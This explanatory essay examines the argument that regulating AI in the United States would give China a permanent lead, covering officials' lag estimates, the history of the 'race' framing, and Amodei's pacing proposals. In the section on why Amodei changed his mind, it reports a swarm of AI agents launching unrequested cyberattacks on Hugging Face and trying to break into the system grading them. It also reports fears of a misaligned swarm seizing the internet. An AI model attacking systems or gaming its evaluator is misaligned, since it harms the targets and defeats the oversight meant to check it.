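# The claim that regulating AI in the United States would give China a permanent lead

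## What the claim says and what it assumes

In the United States, opponents of safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that if the country regulates AI or slows its development, China will take the lead and the United States will never win it back. They mean a lead at the frontier, which is the set of most capable AI models at a given time. Analysts usually measure this lead in months, from when one country reaches a level of AI capability to when the other does. The same period is called a lag when describing the country that is behind.

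The argument is older than the present dispute. In August 2024 California's legislature approved a bill to hold AI companies liable if their tools caused severe harm. A group of AI entrepreneurs and researchers responded in an open letter, quoted in the Taipei Times (2024), that the bill would be catastrophic for innovation and would let countries like China get ahead. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. Two weeks later he signed a slimmer version, with voluntary government testing of powerful models thirty days before release instead of ninety.

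The question became urgent later that year, as AI systems took over more of the work of building their successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, gave both developments as his reasons for wanting slower progress (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Trump replied a day later that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

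### Five premises

Politicians seldom spell out the "never" in the claim. They imply it when they speak of winning, since a race that someone wins is a race that ends. Written out in full, the claim needs five premises:

1. Rules would slow American developers by a meaningful amount.
2. The slowdown would be large compared with the lead that the United States has.
3. China would not slow down as well.
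4. Once behind, the United States could not catch up.
5. Being behind would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

An earlier essay, *Regulate or Compete?*, reduced the matter to two questions: whether regulation is desirable and holds back innovation, and whether the American lead is large enough to withstand the slowdown. Neither question covers how China would respond or whether the United States could regain a lost lead.

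China could slow down because its government agrees to, or because its developers have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, counts the second effect as an argument for American rules even without a treaty. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have weaker models to steal or distil from (distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one).

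Calling China's lead "permanent" assumes that the United States could not catch up. That assumption usually rests on a view about takeoff, the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. Takeoff may be fast or slow. The AI Futures Project marks its start at AI that fully automates coding and follows it to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its illustrative example, getting from the first to the second at full speed takes a year and a half. During takeoff, AI systems would do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Whoever entered takeoff first might then pull away from everyone else.

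The last premise compares two harms, so measurements of speed cannot settle it. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as preferring American killer robots to Chinese ones, and Senator Bernie Sanders as urging companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. A person could agree with Cruz that rules would make the United States lose its lead permanently and still side with Sanders.

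A small example with invented numbers shows how the first three premises can hold while the fourth fails. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, new rules delay its developers by nine months, and China continues at its usual pace. China is then three months ahead. If American developers return to their old pace, that gap remains. But if they have more chips, or can learn from what Chinese developers have already shown to work, they move faster than China and eventually regain the lead. The loss is permanent only if something prevents that recovery.

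China's own history is a rough example with the countries' roles reversed. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to register their public generative models with the government and test them before release, and a model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of the politically and socially sensitive questions in the test. According to Sheehan, some companies waited several months for a decision and others gave up on generative AI altogether. When the rule took effect, China's best models were already far behind those of American developers, who were under no comparable rule, but China then largely caught up with the rule in force. Sheehan attributes this to talent, capital and computing power rather than to the regulation, and he adds that American companies have since regained part of their advantage. The parallel is loose because China had no lead to lose and its rule applied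 more to release than to research.

### What a country can lead in

"The lead in AI" can refer to at least three things. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates compute, models and applications. Developers use compute, or computing power, mostly from specialised chips, to train and run models such as GPT or Claude. Companies, armies and public bodies then use the models in applications, from internet search to factories and weapons.

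According to the blog, the United States is far ahead in compute and therefore ahead in models, since a model's quality depends mainly on the compute behind it. The blog describes applications as China's best chance, because China already does better at most forms of advanced manufacturing. On this reading, Chinese planners accept a lag of a year or two in models for about a decade while they build up their own chip industry. In the meantime they copy what they can, which observers call fast following, and try to get AI into robots, drones and production lines sooner than the Americans do. Kyle Chan similarly wrote in testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

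China could be behind on models and ahead on applications in the same year, and a rule might greatly affect one and barely affect the other. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks anyone who speaks of leading in AI to specify which capabilities they mean, how large the lead is and how long it would last. Most of the dispute about whether a lead would be permanent concerns models, because recursive self-improvement would happen there first.

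### How developers make a frontier model

The delay a rule causes depends on the stage of development it affects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order. Developers collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, alternating between further training and tests until it meets their specifications. They then add filters, tools and an interface, and deploy the system inside the company or to customers.

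Most of the effort goes into the research around these steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

Most current proposals would regulate safety testing by outsiders, which comes late and is short. The British government's AI institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 the following February, according to figures that miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collected from the documents Anthropic publishes with its models. Some testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get days where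 they used to get weeks. A law that restored those weeks would delay a model's release by about that long, but it would not necessarily delay the next model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that leading models spend months in internal use before the public sees them. A company waiting for permission to release a model can keep using it for its own research. Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by mid-2026 AI models were writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

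People worried about dangerous models see a gap in any rule that applies only at release, because a model can be dangerous before then. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, argues for testing earlier in development and for forecasting a model's abilities before training begins. Rules of that kind apply to the research itself, so a month's delay is more likely to slow progress in capability than to postpone sales.

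### What "regulation" covers

Opponents of regulation often speak of it as a single thing. Cruz, whom the Daily Caller News Foundation quoted, has warned against letting regulation choke innovation, "even the supposedly benign kind". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that the China argument changes once one tells the kinds apart (Sunstein (2026), in *AI Regulation and the China Question*). Nobody, he points out, would have held back the Clean Air Act until China passed one, because Americans gain from cleaner American air whatever China does. The proposals for AI fall roughly into five kinds, from the lightest to the heaviest:

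- Disclosure and testing duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act belong here. As Astral Codex Ten summarises them, they would have the largest developers publish their safety policies, leave whistleblowers alone, test whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon, and tell the government if it could. A stronger form, one of the elements that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants in legislation, places outside evaluators within the company with access like that of employees.
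- Approval before release. The developer must satisfy the government before the public gets the model, as in China since 2023. Trump's order of June 2026 provides for testing at the same point, but developers take part by choice.
- Limits on the speed of development, or pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. The AI Futures Project suggests several ways to do this. The government could require companies to spend, say, 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research. It could let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Or it could cap the risk that each company may run, as outside assessors estimate it.
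- A pause in one country. Sanders has proposed halting AI development until Congress can create an agency to oversee it. The AI Futures Project also lists a temporary American pause, on in-house models as well as public ones, as a stopgap until finer rules are ready.
- A pause by agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have good reason to think that progress can resume without catastrophe. The campaign group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China would sign too.

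The five premises apply differently to each kind of regulation. A duty to publish a safety policy might barely delay a developer, in which case the argument fails at the first premise. A one-country pause slows developers by design, so the argument depends on the size of the lead and whether the United States could recover it. If both countries agreed to pause and kept to the agreement, the premise that China carries on would be false.

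Much AI law fits none of these kinds because it governs how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to assess each year whether it discriminates, and to let people appeal the decisions. Astral Codex Ten argues that such rules burden applications, where China competes hardest, and that safety rules for frontier developers mostly do not. Someone who says that "regulation" helps China may mean either kind of rule.

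### Four positions

Trump and many Republicans in Congress make the claim in its full form. They believe the United States must develop AI before China does, and that government should mostly leave developers alone. Some also doubt the dangers that the rules address. Phillips reports that Trump has called the worst fears a hoax.

Amodei and his company, Anthropic, share the concern about China, but they want to protect the lead and use part of it to work on safety. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months through action against distillation and through export controls, which legally limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. Amodei rejects a halt to AI development because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

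Other writers deny that there is a single race to lose. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, predicts that AI capabilities will spread between countries even faster than advanced weapons did. On that view, the United States and China are in a competition with no finish line, and a temporary lead brings little advantage. Sheehan's account of China also supports their position, but for a different reason: it is evidence that a country can regulate AI and compete at the same time.

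Advocates of a mutual halt think the technology is dangerous whichever country builds it first. They want the US and Chinese governments to stop together, and each to verify that the other has stopped.

These camps disagree partly about things that can be measured, such as how long rules delay developers and how large the gap is between American and Chinese models. They also disagree about what China's government would agree to, and about how much of China's progress depends on America's. They disagree more deeply about how fast AI will take off. Someone who expects AI to improve steadily for decades can treat a lag of some months as a setback, while someone who expects a fast takeoff may think those months decide everything. Amodei and the advocates of a halt both take a fast takeoff seriously, but they favor different policies. Amodei thinks developers can build advanced AI safely if they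 slow down, whereas *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that the understanding needed to do so could take decades of research.

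## The case that regulation would lose the lead for good

When Trump called off the signing of his AI order on May 21, 2026, he said that America had a "very substantial lead" and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, 2026). China may not have been his only reason. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several technology executives could not come to the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, says the industry changed his mind.

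In September, after Amodei called for slower progress and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, Trump called the industry's warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and argued that any slowdown would squander the lead over China (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Chinese state media did not welcome the proposal either, calling the slowdown an American strategy of containment, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

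Trump accepts some oversight. On September 29 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. The accord also mentions possible future "laws or regulations" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). That month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

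### How large a lead, and how final a loss

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar" until the first half of 2026, said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could hand China the lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). By his estimate, the ninety days of testing in Trump's first draft would use up a third to a half of that lead if testing delayed research as well as release.

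Other officials give different estimates of the lead, and some contradict themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it at three to six months in the spring of 2026 (Miami Herald, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*), but in late May he told a White House briefing that China was "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). Trump said in January that the United States was leading "by a lot". PolitiFact rated that half true because experts put the gap at a few months (Tuquero (2026), *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). A larger lead weakens the case against a short delay, so Sacks's version of the argument is stronger than Trump's.

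Bessent comes closest to saying that a lost lead would stay lost. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him telling an event hosted by the news site Breitbart in September that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away". Breitbart's headline uses "pull ahead", which is weaker because a rival can be ahead without the gap growing. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" sounds as final, but he does not explain it.

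Most other politicians stop short of saying that the lead would be lost for good. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts the need for "some guardrails" and says that it would be a national security threat to "lose our edge" to China, as Superville and Tang reported. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calls America the superhero of the contest and China the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks says that the country cannot afford to lose to its "biggest adversary", according to an article on his office's website (2026). MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* covers a June 2025 speech in which Sacks himself said only that the repercussions of losing "would be significant". Senator Cruz's preference for American killer robots over Chinese ones is about which country should be ahead, and it doesn't imply that either country's lead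 would be permanent.

### Where the idea of permanence came from

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He argued that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. He was describing an ordinary commercial setback, which a company can reverse.

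In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was not prepared enough to compete with China. It recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. These proposals were meant to strengthen the United States and hold China back, and did not depend on lighter safety rules at home.

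The Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. According to Transformer, part of the motive was a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain "irreversible dominance". One of the officials behind the controls, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

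OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the controls, and a more definite form of the belief then spread through Washington. It held that general AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival could catch up. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea in his essay *Situational Awareness*, where he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

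People who held this view mostly wanted to slow China down. Biden's government restricted China's access to chips and also issued an order on AI oversight at home, evidently seeing no contradiction. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". He was arguing for deregulation by citing the same race with China that Biden's officials had used to justify chip controls.

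Some of the new officials dropped the belief that general AI was imminent, which had been the reason to think that whoever won the race would keep the lead for good. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who agrees with him can still fear that China will get ahead, but needs another reason to think its lead would be permanent.

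### The campaign against state AI laws

The argument's largest practical test was in debates over state laws. In 2024, during the fight over California's AI liability bill, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, ran advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and let China surge ahead.

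Congress considered a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws. In June 2025, a draft from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, put $500 million into a broadband program and denied a share to any state that enforced AI regulation in the next ten years. The trade publication CIO Dive noted criticism of the draft from all sides. Sacks argued for urgency that month. He said people had believed a year earlier that the lead was so large that "we could pretty much do whatever we wanted", but that China was perhaps three to six months behind. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike the freeze from the bill.

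Its supporters turned to the White House and to elections. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 discouraged state regulation. In August OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back sympathetic candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In December Trump announced an executive order for "only One Rulebook", which he signed that week. He wrote in his announcement that America was beating every other country, but that this "won't last long" if fifty states had a say in rules and approvals (post reproduced in Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*).

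Trump's complaint in that post was mainly about the number of rulebooks. Fifty different approval processes could delay a company even if each were mild, and a single federal law, even a strict one, would remove that problem. The case against state laws is therefore weak evidence of how much a single national safety rule would slow companies down. Sacks's complaint about Biden's order is more general because that order was federal.

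### Four ways a loss could become permanent

Proponents name or hint at several mechanisms, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

Self-improving AI would be the most direct route to a permanent loss, because the first country to have it might keep widening its lead. The Biden officials whom Transformer describes had something like this in mind, and Bessent's phrase "pull away" is consistent with it. Trump's position is harder to reconcile with this argument. He says that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and has had the government rename it "Super Intelligence", but he also tells audiences that the robots will not take over.

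Others have military superiority in mind. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that most rapidly brings new technology into war-fighting "wins". Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, says that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. A better army is not enough to make a lead permanent, because the weaker side can usually rearm. The stronger side would have to use force or threats to prevent that. Amodei described a mild version with the roles reversed in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would stay ahead and offer authoritarian states a share of AI's benefits if they liberalised, while those that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. He and others fear that the same strategy could work for China.

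Sacks puts more weight on markets. For him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", a stack that includes chips, models and the software built on them. Once foreign companies and governments had built on Chinese models and chips, switching would be expensive, and the revenue would pay for the next generation of Chinese products. Bessent seems to share this worry when he says that the real threat to AI safety is letting another country set the global standard. Such a loss would be slow and would not require general AI. It would be hard to reverse but not strictly permanent, since newcomers sometimes displace a dominant computer operating system.

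The last mechanism is a loss of money and people. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, warns in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could imperil trillions of dollars in near-term investment and tens of trillions in long-term gains. Trump similarly warned that fifty rulebooks would destroy AI "in its infancy." If investors left, data centers would go up elsewhere, and researchers would follow the computing power. A country can repeal the rule that drove them away, but rebuilding a cluster of companies, suppliers and skilled workers takes years. This would help China in particular only if the money and people went there. They might instead go to the Gulf states or Europe, which would leave the United States poorer without putting China ahead.

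| What would make the loss permanent | Who names or implies it | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI | Biden-era officials; perhaps Bessent | A lead of months grows faster than a rival can close it |
| Military superiority | Wang, Karp, Amodei | The leader uses force or threats to stop others from catching up |
| Dependence on Chinese technology | Sacks, Bessent | Customers cannot afford to switch back |
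| Loss of capital and talent | Heritage Foundation, Trump | Both move to China and stay there |

### Why a small delay might be too much

Officials mostly assert the claim in a sentence or two. Set out as an argument, it has three supports.

The shorter the lead, the more easily a mistake about a law's effects could lose it. A law that delayed developers by two months would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead if Bessent's estimate of three to six months is right, but less than a quarter at the top of Sacks's range. Nobody can predict a delay that precisely, so a legislator who believes the lead is three months and expects a law to cause a one-month delay might easily be wrong by enough to lose it.

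Rules also accumulate. Each one can seem minor to the legislature that passes it, but no one is responsible for the total, and four laws that each cause a two-month delay would together cause eight months of delay. Repeal is slow because a new statute has to pass both houses, and by then agencies and compliance departments have grown up around the old one. The 2025 freeze, a federal attempt to clear away state laws, got almost no votes in the Senate, which supports this point. Executive action is easier to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's order in a day, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in June 2026 his government banned two of Anthropic's models and lifted the ban within weeks. The worry about accumulation therefore applies much more to statutes than to orders that a president can withdraw.

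The third argument is that regulating too little is easier to correct than regulating too much. A country with too few rules this year can add more next year, but if a lost lead is permanent, a country that loses it by overregulating cannot regain it. On this reasoning, a small chance of permanent loss can outweigh a large chance of ordinary harm, so it is sensible to wait until the need for a rule is clear.

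Advocates of safety rules also argue from irreversibility, but they say the mistake that could not be undone is regulating too little, which could lead to an AI system beyond human control or an engineered pandemic. Irreversibility therefore favors deregulation only if those disasters are much less likely than a permanent Chinese lead, or less bad. Trump's claim that the dangers are a "hoax" matters to his case because without it he would have to compare two irreversible losses. Johnson grants that AI might "run away", so he does have to compare them, and he proposed to begin by calling the industry's leaders to a big meeting.

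The thin American lead is also a problem for the claim. If China can threaten that lead from six months behind, a six-month lag is evidently recoverable. Proponents therefore need a reason, beyond the thin lead itself, why the United States would find it harder to catch up than China does now. Self-improving AI would be one, and dependence on Chinese technology might be another.

### The commercial interest behind the claim

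Critics point out that the argument is useful to the people who make it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its submission on Trump's Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

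These facts are good reason to discount what the speakers say without evidence, especially about how large the lead is or how much a rule would cost them, but they do not show that the claim is false. A company that would lose money under a rule may also know better than anyone how long the rule would delay it. Transformer's history acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for some of the policy groups that, by its account, shaped Biden's strategy toward China, so its own position is not wholly detached.

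Opponents of regulation also accuse its supporters of self-interest. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", in which an established company seeks rules that newer rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks added that companies such as Anthropic do not have purely altruistic motives, because they face heavy legal liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted by Garekar). But if rules would ruin the leading companies, those companies are asking for them against their own interest, which ought to make their warnings more credible.

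A better test of sincerity is whether a speaker also supports measures that would protect the lead, even against his own interests. Someone who thinks that falling behind on the way to self-improving AI would be irreversible should want to keep the best chips out of China. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", which would also increase Nvidia's sales. David Sacks likewise argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. His argument is consistent if he expects a permanent lead to come from customers' dependence on American technology, which each chip sale would increase, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that a few months' lead in models will be decisive.

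## The case for protecting the lead and spending part of it on safety

Dario Amodei accepts much of the argument against regulation. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he called "absolutely correct" the objection that China will "just jump ahead and beat us" if American laws slow American developers. But he also wanted protection against the dangers of American companies' AI. He saw one way to get it without falling behind China, though he admitted it might be futile. Export controls would create a lead over China, and developers would use part of that lead to work more carefully. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States might spend six months on safety.

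Aschenbrenner treated a lead as a safety margin in *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to be a year or two ahead rather than a month or two, so that it could give up part of the lead for extra safety work if the most dangerous stage of development required it.

On this view, the United States first widens its lead by keeping chips and model secrets out of China. Its developers then use part of the extra time to test and secure their models. A developer that did this alone would lose customers to the others, so governments require every developer in the democratic countries to do it. Amodei mainly disputes the claim's second premise, because he thinks the United States can keep a slowdown smaller than its lead.

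### Widening the lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has done little, Chinese models trail by a few months, and China is faster to use them in its economy and army.

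Anthropic prefers the first future partly because a close race undermines safety. When rivals are nearly level, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to make rules for fear of falling behind. David Sacks's warning about overregulation is an example of that hesitation.

Anthropic wants the government to widen the lead by stopping chip smuggling, closing off Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centers, and making clear in law that large-scale covert distillation is illegal. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important factor within American control. Security inside the companies also helps protect the lead, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the model without doing the research.

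Anthropic warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. That is hard to reconcile with its expectation that an advantage in chips will produce better algorithms, increasingly with AI doing the research, and so become "a durable lead in AI itself". By that reasoning, a Chinese lead would last if China had more chips. But Anthropic expects the United States to keep its large advantage in chips, which suggests that America would be better placed than China to recover from falling behind.

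### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei used to want the United States to lead with only light rules. In September 2025 he favored "a very loose set of requirements" that would not slow innovation, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025). Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026 Amodei called AI an existential risk but thought it impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By July he had joined more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers in asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

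*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. In it, Amodei describes two developments that changed his mind. The first is AI's growing role in building its successors, which he writes had drastically sped up progress since about that summer. He fears that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was the cyberattack by OpenAI's swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They did little damage. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned with its makers' intentions could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

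He also says he did not support a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

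### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. They examine training processes as well as finished models, and check that the company keeps its promises. Bank supervisors who work inside banks are his precedent.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some agreements would need government help because they are legally difficult, presumably under antitrust law.
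3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second step depends on the evaluators, because without inspection no company could tell whether its rivals had really slowed down.

According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that the democracies, acting alone, can slow down only by the size of their lead, because if they slowed by more, Chinese projects could pull ahead. Within that limit, Amodei says, coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

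The commercial half of that claim is easy to accept, because companies that all slow down equally keep their ranking. The national half is less straightforward. If the United States is nine months ahead and slows by three months while China continues as before, it stays ahead, but its lead shrinks by a third, to six months.

The current lead also leaves little time for safety work. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). In the ChinaTalk interview, he imagined using a quarter of a two-year lead for safety. A quarter of six to twelve months is between six weeks and three months, far less than the extra year or two he hopes for. The United States could get the rest only if it first widened its lead or if China also slowed down.

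*America First* suggests that coordination among American companies alone might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, if Chinese developers would slow down anyway without American models to copy. The essay calls this idea speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign release derives from what American models have publicly shown. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down, as Qi (2026) recounts in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

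Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the September essay the day it appeared, two days after Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing down. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The endorsements did not bind anyone, and in late November Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

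### A draft law and a voluntary trial

Amodei published Part 2 of the essay on November 30. It outlines a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. In Parekh's summary, the law would have five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block a release or an internal training run.
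- Outside evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Above certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, and that model builds another, without humans intervening or understanding the process. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. He does not object to routine uses of AI in AI research, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have long done. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

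He also wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This conflicts with Trump's campaign for a single rulebook.

Anthropic has begun a shorter version of the wait on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according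 to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay sets back Anthropic more than the United States, whose lead depends on whichever American company is in front. If OpenAI or Google keeps going, the delay does little to slow the country but also little to make the world safer, which is why Amodei asked for a law that covers everyone.

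Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day. However, Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a bill, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House might not welcome it.

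### Whether the waits are long enough

Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is almost worthless. He likens the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He supposes that Anthropic builds six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and AI that no one can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the catastrophe by 84 days.

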